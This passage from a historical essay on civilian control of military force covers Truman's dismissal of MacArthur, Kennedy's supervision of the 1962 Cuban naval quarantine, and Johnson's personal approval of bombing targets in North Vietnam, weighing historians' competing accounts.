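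### The order to clear statements, and the spoiled peace offer

Once the offensive had failed, MacArthur took his case to the press. On 1 December he called the ban on attacking Chinese bases an enormous handicap, "without precedent in military history". Truman responded on 5 December by ordering officials to clear statements on foreign policy with the State Department and those on military policy with the Department of Defense.

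The instruction went to the whole executive branch, although Truman had MacArthur in mind. It is usually called the "gag order", a name Pearlman thinks is too strong because a follow-up message told commanders that the aim was not to prohibit speeches. MacArthur complied at first. He submitted a communiqué on 9 December, the Chiefs objected to it, and for two months he argued only through official channels.

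MacArthur broke the order on 13 February and again on 7 March, and was not punished. In the March statement he complained that governments had still not made vital decisions about the war. He was right, because through March the State Department and the Chiefs were each waiting for the other to propose a course of action, according to another chapter on Korean War Online.

By then the front was back near the 38th parallel, and Truman planned to announce that the United Nations was ready to discuss a settlement. The Joint Chiefs told MacArthur of the plan on 20 March. Four days later he issued his own statement, offering to meet the enemy commander in the field. He mocked China's military power and warned that attacks on its coast and bases would put the country at risk of "imminent military collapse". Allied governments asked whether American policy had changed, and Truman dropped his announcement.

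MacArthur later called this a routine communiqué and pointed out that he had twice called on the enemy to surrender without objection from Washington. The comparison is weak, because this time he knew the president was about to speak. Still, he may not have prevented a ceasefire, since the Chinese and North Koreans were already preparing the offensive they launched on 22 April. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum on the Substance of Discussions* records Rusk telling the Chiefs in April that foreign governments were wrong to think the prospects for negotiation had improved.

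### The decision to dismiss him

Truman responded mildly at first, having the Chiefs remind MacArthur of the December order. But MacArthur had already written to Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, agreeing with him about using Nationalist troops and adding that there was "no substitute for victory". Martin read the letter to the House on 5 April. The letter was dated 20 March, so MacArthur had done nothing new since the reminder.

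Truman wrote in his memoirs that MacArthur's statement of 24 March had convinced him to dismiss the general. Pearlman calls this a myth that Truman began to spread within weeks. In his diary (Truman Library, 1951), Truman first accused MacArthur of "rank insubordination" on 6 April, after Martin had read MacArthur's letter to the House. Pearlman thinks the letter was decisive because it turned a complaining general into an ally of the opposition party. The diary is not wholly reliable either. According to it, all four of Truman's closest advisers urged dismissal on 7 April, but Schnabel and Watson find that Marshall and Bradley were still holding back that day. Marshall had worried that Congress might retaliate by blocking military spending.

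Acheson warned Truman that he faced the biggest fight of his administration and would need the support of every senior adviser. The Chiefs met on Sunday 8 April and agreed that, from a military point of view, MacArthur should go. They said a president needs a field commander who accepts his policy, and that if MacArthur stayed, many Americans would conclude that civilians no longer controlled the armed forces. On Monday all four advisers supported MacArthur's removal, and Truman told them of the decision he had already made.

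Truman wanted the secretary of the army to tell MacArthur in person that he had been dismissed, but the instructions never reached the secretary. Then word came that a Chicago newspaper had the story, so the White House called reporters in at one in the morning to announce it. An aide heard the news on the radio and told MacArthur's wife, who told him.

### The atomic bombs and a trusted commander

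While Truman was consulting his advisers, the Chiefs were preparing for the possibility that the Soviet Union would enter the war. On 5 April they approved a draft order that would let the commander in Tokyo bomb air bases in Manchuria and on China's Shantung peninsula if his forces came under major air attack from outside Korea. Truman, Marshall and Acheson agreed to it within days. The Chiefs would normally have sent the order to MacArthur for planning, but they kept its existence from him because, as Bradley later wrote, they feared he might "make a premature decision in carrying it out".

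On 6 April 1951, Truman agreed to transfer nine atomic bombs to military custody, an exception to the civilian custody he had insisted on in 1948. The bombs went to Guam.

Some historians connect this transfer with the dismissal, arguing that the Chiefs wanted a commander they trusted in Tokyo before the bombs went forward, and that getting the bombs made them more willing to support Truman against a famous general. The timing fits, and the hidden order shows that the Chiefs did not trust MacArthur with a decision about bombing China. But the reasons they gave on 8 April did not include atomic weapons, and the bombers belonged to Strategic Air Command, not to MacArthur. The argument is stronger if the Chiefs worried that he could bomb Manchuria too soon and start a wider war in which Truman might have to decide whether to use the bombs.

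On 28 April the Chiefs gave Matthew Ridgway, MacArthur's successor, the power they had hidden from MacArthur. Ridgway was to seek their advice first "if at all possible". The British had objected to giving any commander such authority in advance. Ridgway had already sent his army commander a message headed "Prevention of World War III", in which he reserved every decision on retaliation for himself and accepted that his subordinates might find the limits unreasonable. Replacing MacArthur with a commander he trusted let Truman loosen his control over one of the most dangerous decisions of the war.

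MacArthur's views on atomic weapons are easy to exaggerate. Records from the time show that in July 1950 he told Vandenberg that he saw "a unique use for the atomic bomb" in cutting off Chinese troops if they entered North Korea. By early December he had discussed atomic targets in China with his staff, but according to his air commander's diary, he advised Washington to put off any decision. In late January 1951 he refused even to consider a plan to bring the weapons forward to cover a retreat. The best-known account of his views comes from interviews he gave in 1954, which newspapers published after his death in 1964. He described a plan to drop between 30 and 50 atomic bombs and lay a belt of radioactive cobalt across the enemy's supply routes. The interviews are good evidence of how he talked three years after his dismissal, but not of what he had asked Truman to approve.

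Truman had done more than MacArthur to alarm the allies about the atomic bomb. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), he hinted at a press conference on 30 November 1950 that the bomb was an option in Korea and added that the field commander would be in charge of its use. The White House had to correct him the same day.

### The Senate hearings and the cost to Truman

Protesters burned Truman in effigy, and senior members of Congress discussed impeaching him. MacArthur addressed a joint session of Congress on 19 April, and New York gave him a parade that drew the largest crowds in the city's history. John Foster Dulles, who was negotiating the peace treaty with Japan, could not say when he would return to Tokyo until the political situation at home was clearer, according to the Office of the Historian.

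Two Senate committees held joint hearings from 3 May to 27 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The sessions were closed, but officials released a transcript each day with sensitive passages removed. MacArthur claimed that the Joint Chiefs had shared his views on strategy. Each of them contradicted him, and Bradley said in testimony made public that MacArthur's strategy would involve the country in "the wrong war, in the wrong place".

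Brands thinks the secret testimony did MacArthur more damage. Republican senators learned how thinly stretched American forces were, and they quietly stopped treating him as an alternative to Truman. This is plausible but hard to prove, since by Brands's own account the senators never said why. The committees' joint statement mentioned MacArthur once and made no finding on his dismissal. The chairmen, both Democrats, saw no need to make a hero of Truman, and by not issuing a majority report they also avoided a Republican condemnation of him.

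Truman therefore could not make the best case for his policy in public. The testimony that most strongly supported limiting the war would also have revealed to Moscow and Beijing how vulnerable American forces were.

### Disobedience, dissent or a dispute over policy

The American Institute in Taiwan's *Recall of General Douglas MacArthur (1951)* draws the usual lesson that the dismissal was right whatever the merits of Truman's policy, because the Constitution gives foreign policy to the president and no general may challenge it on his own. This is correct about who had the authority, and few of the senators who were angriest about the dismissal denied that Truman had the power to order it. The lesson is less helpful for understanding what MacArthur had done wrong.

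Bradley said there was little evidence that MacArthur had ever failed to carry out a direct order from the Chiefs. This is hard to reconcile with the advance of American troops to the border or the bombing of the bridges, his most dangerous departures from instructions. Washington tolerated both while he seemed to be winning. Truman finally dismissed him over a series of public statements, several of which broke a written order. The Truman Library (1951) lists the papers that the White House released to justify the dismissal, none of which concerns a military operation: the December order, the Chiefs' two March messages, MacArthur's statement of 24 March and his letter to Martin.

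The statements still affected escalation. An opponent who reads a threat to attack his coast, signed by the commander who would carry it out, has to decide whether it is government policy, and so do allies with troops in the same war. MacArthur was entitled to disagree, and he had done so properly for two months that winter, but by March he was making it impossible for other governments to know who spoke for the United States.

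Dismissal is also a late and damaging way for a leader to regain control. In Feaver's theory, obedience depends on the expectation of punishment, and MacArthur had good reason to expect none. Truman had let him off in August to avoid humiliating him, in December to keep a beaten general from losing face before the enemy, and in February and March for no stated reason.

An earlier dismissal might not have kept China out of the war. Chinese troops had begun crossing the Yalu before MacArthur ordered American troops to the border. If he had followed the September directive exactly, South Korean soldiers would still have advanced towards China with Truman's approval.

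## Kennedy and the naval quarantine of Cuba, 1962

On 24 October 1962 the United States Navy began a "quarantine" of Cuba, a cordon of warships with orders to keep offensive weapons from reaching the island. Ten days earlier, an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites there. President John F. Kennedy wanted the missiles removed without a war, and he and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to decide from Washington how the Navy should treat individual ships.

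Kennedy feared the kind of drift that had occurred under Truman, who let MacArthur advance to the Yalu one step at a time. He had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, about how Europe's leaders lost control of events in 1914, and had suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff read it too. His naval aide told Bouchard that Kennedy wanted the chiefs to "think, not just plow ahead". Kennedy had also distrusted military advice since April 1961, when a landing by American-backed exiles at Cuba's Bay of Pigs failed within days.

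### Why Kennedy chose a quarantine

Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October and gathered a group of advisers who became the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. Utz (1993), in *Cordon of Steel*, describes the three options they weighed: bombing Cuba, probably followed by an invasion; using military pressure to back up negotiations; or offering concessions in return for the missiles' removal. Kennedy and most of the group rejected concessions at once because they thought the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had deceived them.

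The Joint Chiefs wanted to attack Cuba. But bombing would kill Cuban civilians and Soviet soldiers, and according to The Maritime Executive's *Defusing the Cuban Missile Crisis*, nobody could guarantee that it would destroy every missile site. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*, Kennedy told the Chiefs on 19 October that the Soviet Union might respond by taking Berlin, which could lead to nuclear war.

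The advisers also disagreed about how wars start. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and several civilians thought American military superiority made it unlikely that Soviet leaders would choose war. Kennedy, McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, worried that a clash might escalate out of control.

A quarantine let Kennedy begin with the least violent military option and keep the others available. The Navy's report in *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* (Navy Department Library) gives the planned order as a limited blockade, a complete blockade, selective air strikes and finally an invasion. A blockade is an act of war in international law. Pocalyko (1987) argues that by calling it a quarantine, Kennedy let Soviet leaders choose whether to treat the blockade as an act of war. Kennedy also set no deadline when he announced the quarantine on television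 on 22 October.

The quarantine could not remove missiles that had already arrived. Utz counts 42 medium-range missiles in Cuba by October, and four launch sites appeared fully operational on the day of Kennedy's speech. Bouchard thinks Kennedy preserved his options carefully but never worked out how to use them. The Executive Committee reviewed military operations in "incredible detail" but rarely planned beyond the next step.

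### From the White House to the ships

Under a 1958 reorganisation, orders were supposed to go from the president to the secretary of defense and then straight to the regional commander. In practice, McNamara gave them to Taylor, who passed them to Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy. Anderson passed them to Admiral Robert Dennison, the Atlantic commander in Norfolk, Virginia, and Dennison passed them to Vice Admiral Alfred Ward, who commanded the quarantine ships. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Joint Chiefs had named Anderson as their representative for the operation. He ran the operation from Flag Plot, the Navy's command centre in the Pentagon, where wall charts showed the position of every ship of interest.

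Bouchard argues that this system did not suit the way Kennedy wanted to command. It assumed that an admiral at sea would receive an aim and some limits and work out the rest himself. McNamara had not adapted it for close control before the crisis, and he and his assistants did not know the military's jargon or radio procedures. White House attempts to use the radio clogged Dennison's circuits, and he had to tell the Washington stations to stay off them.

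Most of the control was therefore indirect. On 20 October McNamara gave Anderson about four hours to write the policy papers and instructions for a limited blockade, and the Navy later followed Anderson's plan closely. McNamara approved the detailed rules the following night. A destroyer would signal a suspect ship to stop. If it did not, the destroyer would fire across its bow and then at non-vital parts of the ship, if possible without hurting anyone. A party with Russian speakers would then board and inspect the cargo. If the crew refused a search, the Americans would take the ship by force, and if they met organised resistance they were to destroy the ship.

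Under these rules, the Navy could have ended up sinking a Soviet merchant ship, so the choice of which ships to stop mattered a great deal. Kennedy kept that decision largely for himself.

### Which ships to stop

On the evening of 23 October, Anderson and Dennison picked two Soviet freighters, the *Kimovsk* and the *Gagarin*, as the first targets. The next morning, radio fixes showed that several Soviet ships had slowed or turned back, and the White House ordered the Navy to watch the *Kimovsk* but not intercept her. George Ball, the under secretary of state, then suggested not stopping any ships, since the Soviets had apparently turned back all those carrying offensive weapons. Admiral Claude Ricketts, Anderson's deputy, objected that it would look bad to declare a blockade and never stop anything. The other advisers gradually came to agree with him.

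The first Soviet ship to reach the line was the tanker *Bucharest*. Ward's ships had instructions not to let it through, but they lost contact overnight and found it already inside the line on the morning of 25 October. The destroyer *Gearing* hailed it in Russian. Photographs showed no cargo on its deck, and the Americans let it proceed. Kennedy ordered the Navy not to make a Soviet-bloc ship the first one it boarded. At 11 a.m. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, telephoned from the White House to say that the Navy should board a ship from outside the bloc that day, though not a tanker.

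According to the Navy Department Library report, this sudden change scattered the destroyers, which had been heading for the ships closest to the line. The Navy preferred to stop a British ship, considered a Greek one and settled on the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter. One destroyer's crew mistook an East German cruise ship for the *Marucla* and closed on it. The Executive Committee discussed whether to stop the cruise ship too, and the destroyer followed it until 10:30 that night, when the crew received word to let it pass.

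A naval log in the National Security Archive records that the *Marucla* sent a message that evening confirming she was taking sulphur to Cuba. Sailors boarded her soon after dawn on 26 October, checked her papers, opened one hold and released her. Utz explains that the advisers had expected no trouble because American intelligence knew that the Soviet Union did not send weapons in neutral ships. She was the only ship the Navy boarded before Khrushchev gave way two days later.

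Kennedy decided what kind of ship the Navy should board and when, and naval officers found one that matched. Pocalyko is therefore nearly right that the president made every boarding decision.

Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, wrote in his memoir that the president had the line moved from 800 miles out to 500 to give Khrushchev more time. This well-known detail is less certain. Utz finds that the Joint Chiefs had already chosen 500 nautical miles on 20 October, and Bouchard says only that the president gave "some sort of order" on 23 October to delay boarding Soviet ships. There is good evidence that the president wanted to give Khrushchev time, but not that he had the line moved.

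### The quarrel in Flag Plot

The best-known scene of the quarantine is an argument between McNamara and Anderson. In the familiar version, which the journalist Elie Abel published in 1966, McNamara came to Flag Plot on the evening of 24 October and asked what the Navy would do if a Soviet ship refused to stop. Anderson held up a manual of naval regulations and said the answer was in there. McNamara replied that he did not care what John Paul Jones, the Navy's hero of the 1770s, would have done. Anderson then told him to go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

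Anderson gave his own account alongside Pocalyko's article. He said McNamara had asked highly classified questions in front of people who were not cleared to hear the answers, so Anderson took him into an inner room, where McNamara heard the whole story and seemed satisfied. As they left, Anderson suggested they both return to their offices, adding "we'll take care of things." He realised only later that this had angered McNamara.

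Both versions contain the parting remark, which makes it the best-supported part of the story. Anderson does not mention the manual or John Paul Jones in his account. The date is also uncertain. According to the Navy Department Library report, McNamara and Gilpatric visited the Navy's intelligence room at about 9.45 p.m. on 24 October, but Ricketts was on duty for Anderson that evening. The report places Anderson and McNamara there together the following night, in "considerable discussion" about how to stop aircraft. It records no quarrel on either night, but this proves little because the report came from Anderson's own office.

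Bouchard notes that McNamara received a briefing in Flag Plot at ten every evening and followed ship movements closely. This corrects the impression that he burst in on an operation the Navy was hiding from him.

If McNamara did ask what would happen when a ship refused to stop, he was asking about rules he had approved three days earlier. He probably wanted to decide whether to apply them to a particular Soviet ship on a particular day. Anderson thought his job was to issue the rules and trust his commanders. On 23 October he had told McNamara in a memorandum, "I do not intend to interfere with Dennison" unless new intelligence arrived. He also complained that McNamara wanted him to check that a Russian speaker was aboard each ship, when Dennison had already said he would see to it.

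Anderson had a point about the language officers. But McNamara was right that stopping a Soviet ship was a political act, and officers could not learn from a manual whether Khrushchev needed another day to reply. Kennedy did not reappoint Anderson in 1963 and instead made him ambassador to Portugal. The quarrel may not have been the only reason, because Anderson and McNamara also clashed over a new fighter aircraft and a military pay bill.

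### Signals to Soviet submarines

McNamara tried to make the hunt for Soviet submarines safer. On 23 October he asked Vice Admiral Charles Griffin how the Navy could signal a submerged submarine to surface. Griffin recommended a practice depth charge, since nobody knew whether American underwater telephones would work with Soviet ones. Washington would send Moscow a description of the signal, and a submarine that heard it was supposed to surface and head east.

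In Robert Kennedy's account of the next morning, which Pocalyko retells, the president learned that a submarine had moved between two Soviet ships near the quarantine line. The president asked whether there was any way to avoid having the first exchange with a submarine, and McNamara said there was no alternative. Robert Kennedy felt that his brother had started events but "no longer had control over them".

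At about nine, an hour before the quarantine began, Flag Plot received its first sign that the ships were turning back. Officers considered it inconclusive and did not tell McNamara. For part of that morning, the president and his advisers may have been worrying about a confrontation that Khrushchev had already decided to avoid.

Anderson warned his fleet commanders on 22 October that Soviet submarines might attack the carriers without warning, so they had good reason to hunt the submarines hard. On 27 October American destroyers dropped signalling charges around B-59, one of four Soviet submarines on their way to Cuba. The Americans did not know that each submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. B-59 was hot and short of air, its batteries were low, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, had lost contact with Moscow. Soviet submariners later said they had never received the description of the signals.

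Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on board, recalled that Savitsky thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Orlov said that Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, helped talk Savitsky out of it. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky came so close to firing. By Arkhipov's own account, the worst moment came after the submarine surfaced, when low-flying American aircraft fired near it and blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights.

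These recollections are decades old and conflict. Whichever is right, the decision lay with a few exhausted officers whom neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could reach, and the torpedo had no equivalent of the coded locks Kennedy had ordered for American weapons in Europe that June. The destroyers' crews disobeyed no one in using the kind of signal McNamara had asked for, but it frightened the submarine's crew, whom it was meant to reassure.

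According to the Navy Department Library report, Admiral George Anderson, the Chief of Naval Operations, remarked on 30 October that the Soviets were "providing excellent submarine services" for training his anti-submarine forces.

### The bomber alert and the U-2 over Siberia

Kennedy and McNamara concentrated on the quarantine line and paid less attention to other forces that could alarm Moscow. On 24 October General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, put his bombers and missiles one step short of readiness for general war. He sent the alert messages uncoded, so Soviet officials knew at once. Utz writes that Power had not cleared the alert with the Department of Defense. The political scientist Scott Sagan later concluded that the Joint Chiefs had ordered the alert, but that Power himself decided to send the messages uncoded, which gave Moscow a nuclear signal that his leaders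 had not chosen.

Three days later, a U-2 from Alaska flew into Soviet airspace over north-eastern Siberia. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, had been collecting air samples near the North Pole to detect Soviet nuclear tests, and got lost when the northern lights hid the stars he was steering by. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and the American fighters sent to protect him carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

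Maultsby's flight was a routine mission that nobody had thought to cancel, even though another U-2 had strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin in late August and Moscow had protested.

Even near the quarantine line, the White House did not control everything that might alarm a Soviet crew. On 27 October, an Air Force plane found the Soviet tanker *Groznyy* and made mock bombing runs to try to stop it, according to Utz. The tanker kept going until it reached the line early the next morning, then stopped.

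### The reprisal Kennedy withheld

On 23 October the Executive Committee agreed that if a U-2 was shot down over Cuba, it would recommend striking the anti-aircraft missile site most likely to have fired. Kennedy let McNamara make the decision if nobody could reach the president. Two days later, the Joint Chiefs told Dennison to be ready to strike all the Soviet-built anti-aircraft missile sites in Cuba within two hours of losing a U-2.

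On the morning of 27 October, a Soviet battery in eastern Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals on the island gave the order without Moscow's approval after they failed to reach their commander, Issa Pliyev. They expected an American attack and thought the aircraft had photographed their positions. Khrushchev had lost control of a decision that could escalate the crisis because subordinates had to decide quickly and could not get an answer. Kennedy might have lost control in the same way.

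Officials in Washington learned of the U-2's loss gradually. At about 2.45 p.m. the aircraft was an hour overdue, and a news report quoted Cuba's defence minister as saying that anti-aircraft guns had fired on hostile aircraft. Admiral Anderson was in Norfolk watching a football match, with a special telephone in his box, and Griffin was standing in for him. Later in the afternoon, pilots of low-flying reconnaissance aircraft also reported gunfire, and Griffin called for the plan for limited retaliation.

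The Joint Chiefs had by then issued a timetable that called for strikes on one or all of the anti-aircraft sites within two hours of a loss, and a full air attack on Cuba within 12 hours if the fighting escalated that far. The Navy Department Library report refers at this point to "the order to strike" the sites, although the order of 25 October had only told Dennison to prepare. After two days of planning, some officers may have seen little difference between being ready to strike and having permission to do so.

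Kennedy did not give permission for the strikes. Bouchard finds that he postponed them until the Soviets had a chance to react to his latest proposal. The proposal, sent to Khrushchev at 8.05 p.m., accepted his offer of the previous day to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. Robert Kennedy also warned that military action would follow unless the Soviets committed themselves by the next day, and privately gave informal assurances that American missiles would leave Turkey.

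An automatic rule would have led to an attack before this diplomacy had finished. If the two hours had started when the Executive Committee met at four o'clock, American aircraft would have hit the sites by six. Soviet soldiers manned the sites, so Khrushchev would have learned of their deaths before he received Kennedy's terms or at about the same time. He would have had to decide whether the offer still stood while his officers asked to retaliate for an attack provoked by a shot he had not ordered.

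The strike would also have been hard to keep small. The remaining batteries would probably have fired at the attacking aircraft, and more losses would have strengthened the case for the next step. On the Joint Chiefs' timetable, a full air attack could have begun before dawn on 28 October. News that Khrushchev had ordered the missiles dismantled reached Anderson's office at about 9.20 that morning.

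This sequence is not certain, because Khrushchev was already looking for a way to end the crisis and a limited strike might have hurried him. There was also a reasonable case for automatic retaliation. Pilots still had to photograph the sites, and an opponent who shoots down one aircraft without consequences may try for another. The threat of a reprisal is also more credible if no leader can call it off, an idea related to Thomas Schelling's theory of shared risk. But the Soviet government could have acted on this rule only if it knew of the rule and controlled its own batteries, and on 27 October it did not control the battery that fired.

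The planning was still useful because it let Kennedy postpone the reprisal without giving it up. According to the Navy Department Library report, 16 aircraft in Florida were on 30 minutes' notice on 28 October to attack selected sites. The commanders had rejected the Air Force's proposal to use bombs and chosen a low-level attack with rockets, cannon and napalm, which they expected to damage a smaller area.

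### How much close control achieved

Many people in Washington concluded that precise management of the Navy had kept the peace. Pocalyko thinks this belief shaped the next 25 years, in which presidents increasingly issued rules of engagement that let commanders do only what the rules listed. In 1962, the Navy had asked for rules that listed only what it could not do, and the administration had refused.

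The belief that Kennedy's control over the Navy prevented escalation is partly justified. The Navy might have chased the *Kimovsk*, a Soviet ship that was already retreating, if the White House had not ordered it to hold off. It would probably also have joined in bombing Soviet soldiers if Kennedy had not decided against air strikes on 27 October. Each was a single decision, made with enough time to consider what Khrushchev was trying to do. But Khrushchev had turned his weapons ships around before the Navy stopped any ship, so Kennedy's close attention to boarding probably mattered less than his admirers thought.

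Bouchard describes leaders who attended to a few areas and left the rest to a system they barely understood. His criticism is hard to rebut for the submarines, because McNamara had chosen the signal but could not know how it sounded inside B-59. But if Kennedy had supervised every destroyer and flight more closely, he would have had less time to decide about the reprisal.

Good indirect control is a weak explanation for the outcome as a whole, although Anderson's explanation was that good commanders, left alone, did their jobs. The *Gearing* did handle the *Bucharest* tactfully, and the plan that Anderson's staff wrote in a morning worked well. But the destroyers around B-59 were also following approved procedures, and the Navy boarded only one ship, which its leaders had picked because it was harmless. The rule to destroy a ship whose crew resisted was therefore never tested with a Soviet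 crew.

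## Johnson's approval of bombing targets in Vietnam, 1965 to 1968

Kennedy had to supervise the quarantine closely for only a few days, but Lyndon Johnson tried to supervise an air campaign for more than three and a half years. Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam, began on 2 March 1965 with attacks on a supply depot and a small naval base, and ended on 31 October 1968. Johnson, who kept Robert McNamara as defense secretary, chose many of the targets himself and sometimes the route and number of aircraft.

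Johnson wanted to slow the movement of men and supplies to the communist forces in South Vietnam, raise morale in the South, and punish the North's leaders for continuing the war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had proposed a much faster campaign against 94 targets, in stages over 12 weeks. *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* (Parks, 1982) reports that McNamara's own lawyer cleared the target list. Johnson and McNamara rejected the plan and instead began bombing in the south of North Vietnam, then gradually moved north.

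Thompson (2000), in *To Hanoi and Back*, an official Air Force history, connects Johnson's caution over bombing targets with China's entry into the Korean War, which Johnson had watched from the Senate. Johnson's advisers also believed that threatening an important target would influence Hanoi more than destroying it, so they preferred to bomb trivial targets first. The early raids sent a weak signal. Almost two weeks passed between the first and the second, and Maxwell Taylor, then ambassador in Saigon, feared that the enemy had noticed only "a few isolated thunderclaps" (*Rolling Thunder*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

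### How a target reached the president

Parks describes a chain with six main steps:

1. The Seventh Air Force in Saigon and the Navy's carrier force in the Gulf of Tonkin nominated targets and coordinated their lists in a joint committee.
2. The Air Force and Navy headquarters in the Pacific passed the lists to Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the Pacific commander in Hawaii, who reviewed them.
3. The Joint Chiefs weighed the military value and political effect of each target and set priorities.
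4. McNamara gave the Chiefs' list to his civilian staff for international security affairs, who reassessed it and proposed restrictions on each attack.
5. The State Department checked that the raids would not disturb a peace initiative, and the secretaries of defense and state discussed the list.
6. Johnson made the final choice, typically over lunch on a Tuesday.

The target list changed most at the fourth step, when McNamara's civilian staff reviewed it. The staff judged targets one at a time, while officers had judged them as parts of a system. For example, the military wanted to bomb a factory that made 11,000 tyres a year, because North Vietnam had 15,000 trucks on its supply routes and few spare tyres. The staff replied that the factory made only 30 tyres a day, fewer than any American manufacturer. According to Parks, they also raised the estimates of civilian deaths and aircraft losses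 without consulting military experts.

At the lunch, each target had a single sheet giving its military value, the risk to American aircrews, the likely civilian casualties and the danger to foreigners. Parks says that the guests graded each target on these four points and that Johnson studied the averages before choosing. The guests were usually the secretaries of state and defense, the national security adviser and the press secretary. Cohen admired wartime leaders who argued bluntly with their officers, but General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, missed most of the lunches, attending about three a quarter.

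Johnson approved perhaps a dozen targets at a time, often fewer. At first each approval lapsed after a week, so if clouds prevented an attack in that time, he had to approve the target again. In 1966 he began approving programmes that lasted one to four months. He sometimes also set detailed terms for an attack. When he approved the bombing of the oil depots at Hanoi and Haiphong in June 1966, the White House required good visibility, experienced pilots and a single line of approach that avoided populated areas.

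### The zones around Hanoi, Haiphong and the Chinese border

Johnson also controlled the bombing indirectly, through zones that applied to every mission. The zone distances are in nautical miles, which are about 15 per cent longer than ordinary miles.

| Area | Restricted zone | Prohibited zone |
|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, the capital | 30 miles from the centre | 10 miles from the centre, added in December 1966 |
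| Haiphong, the main port | 10 miles from the centre | 4 miles from the centre, added in June 1967 |
| Chinese border | 30 miles deep in the west, 25 miles deep east of 106° longitude | None |

Pilots needed White House approval for most targets in a restricted zone, although they gained standing permission to attack missile sites and railway traffic around Hanoi. Strike aircraft could not fly over a prohibited zone without special authorisation, and they could not fire back at guns inside it.

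These limits addressed real dangers. Early in the campaign, more than 100,000 Chinese labourers and anti-aircraft troops came to North Vietnam to maintain and defend its railways. Soviet ships unloaded at Haiphong, and in July 1965 a Soviet crew fired the first missile to shoot down an American aircraft in the war. Johnson's advisers also worried that attacking North Vietnam's airfields might kill Soviet or Chinese advisers, or that the surviving fighters might move to bases in China, which the Air Force and its supporters would then press him to bomb too.

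Thompson suspects that Johnson overestimated the danger. China kept larger forces on its Soviet border than on its Vietnamese one, and Hanoi had its own reasons for not wanting a huge Chinese army in the country. China never entered the war as it had in Korea, but that does not show whether the zones kept it out or were never needed.

### A target list from August to December 1966

The 52nd bombing programme began as two competing target lists from Hawaii in August 1966. Pacific Air Forces wanted to hit the Thai Nguyen ironworks, the Yen Vien railyard and the Van Dien truck depot. The railyard and the depot were within about five miles of the centre of Hanoi. Sharp still preferred oil targets and put the fuel dumps at Ha Gia and Can Thon first. The joint staff in Washington combined the lists and added a cement plant and two power plants in Haiphong.

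Johnson took three months to approve the programme. He did so on 10 November, but the next day he deferred the ironworks, the cement plant and both power plants because the British foreign secretary was about to visit Moscow and might learn whether Hanoi would talk. Wheeler told Sharp that the delay would end with the visit on 25 November, but it lasted until February.

The railyard and the truck depot remained approved targets, but cloud prevented strikes on them for three weeks. On 30 November a Polish diplomat gave the American ambassador in Saigon ten points that Hanoi was said to accept as a basis for talks in Warsaw. The sky cleared on 2 December, and the Navy bombed the depot that day. The Air Force bombed the railyard on 4 December. Poland's foreign minister complained, and when he heard that the dates had depended on the weather, he objected that policy was more important than weather.

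Washington did not change the programme, and aircraft returned to both targets on 13 and 14 December. The Poles then reported that North Vietnam was no longer interested in talks. Some Air Force pilots had also mistaken a railyard much closer to central Hanoi for Yen Vien. Harrison Salisbury of the New York Times arrived later that month and reported damage to homes in the city. Johnson responded to the failure in Warsaw by creating the ten-mile prohibited zone.

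Johnson had thought about diplomacy when he approved the targets in November, but the timing of the raids depended on the weather. He could have reconsidered in the nine days between the first raid on the railyard and the next attacks, but chose not to. The talks might have failed anyway, since Thompson doubts that Hanoi was ready to negotiate seriously. But a leader who approves a target in advance has to keep checking whether his reasons still hold, and Johnson had to do this for many targets.

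### How much of the bombing Johnson controlled

Johnson did not individually approve most air attacks on North Vietnam, although a reprint of the Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967) opens with a boast that it attributes to him, "They can't even bomb an outhouse without my approval." By the end of 1966 he had personally approved more than 200 targets, while still refusing many of the original 94. But of the 106,000 sorties (single flights by single aircraft) over North Vietnam that year, Parks counts only about 1,000 against the 22 fixed targets that the White House had authorised. Nearly all the rest were armed reconnaissance, in which pilots patrolled roads and railways for trucks and other targets within the limits Johnson had set.

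Johnson directly controlled about one sortie in a hundred, including many of the most politically sensitive raids. These were also among the most dangerous. From July to September 1966, the United States lost 51 aircraft in the region around Hanoi and Haiphong. The Air Force lost more than 25 attack aircraft there per 1,000 attack sorties, while earlier losses in South-East Asia had rarely exceeded three per 1,000. Its losses over North Vietnam and Laos together included more than 300 F-105s, the fighter-bomber that did much of the bombing. A CIA estimate that McNamara received around the end of 1966 put deaths on the ground from the bombing at up to 29,000, including more than 2,000 civilians who were not war workers.

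### The officers' objections and the Stennis hearings

Officers objected most to gradualism, the policy of increasing pressure in small steps. It gave North Vietnam time to organise half a million people to repair roads and move supplies, assign another quarter of a million to air defence, and import 2,000 generators in case it lost its power stations. The zones also helped the defenders. Missiles inside Hanoi's prohibited zone could hit aircraft 17 nautical miles away, but pilots were not allowed to attack them. North Vietnamese crews learned to put guns beside villages and dikes.

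Officers and civilians also disagreed about where to cut the supply line. McNamara said it made no difference whether a rifle was stopped on its way into North Vietnam or on its way out. Harold Brown, the civilian secretary of the Air Force, answered that destroying goods near the source did more to reduce the flow. One pilot told a senator that he expected to risk his life for his country, but not in a multimillion-dollar aircraft "bombing an empty barracks or a bus".

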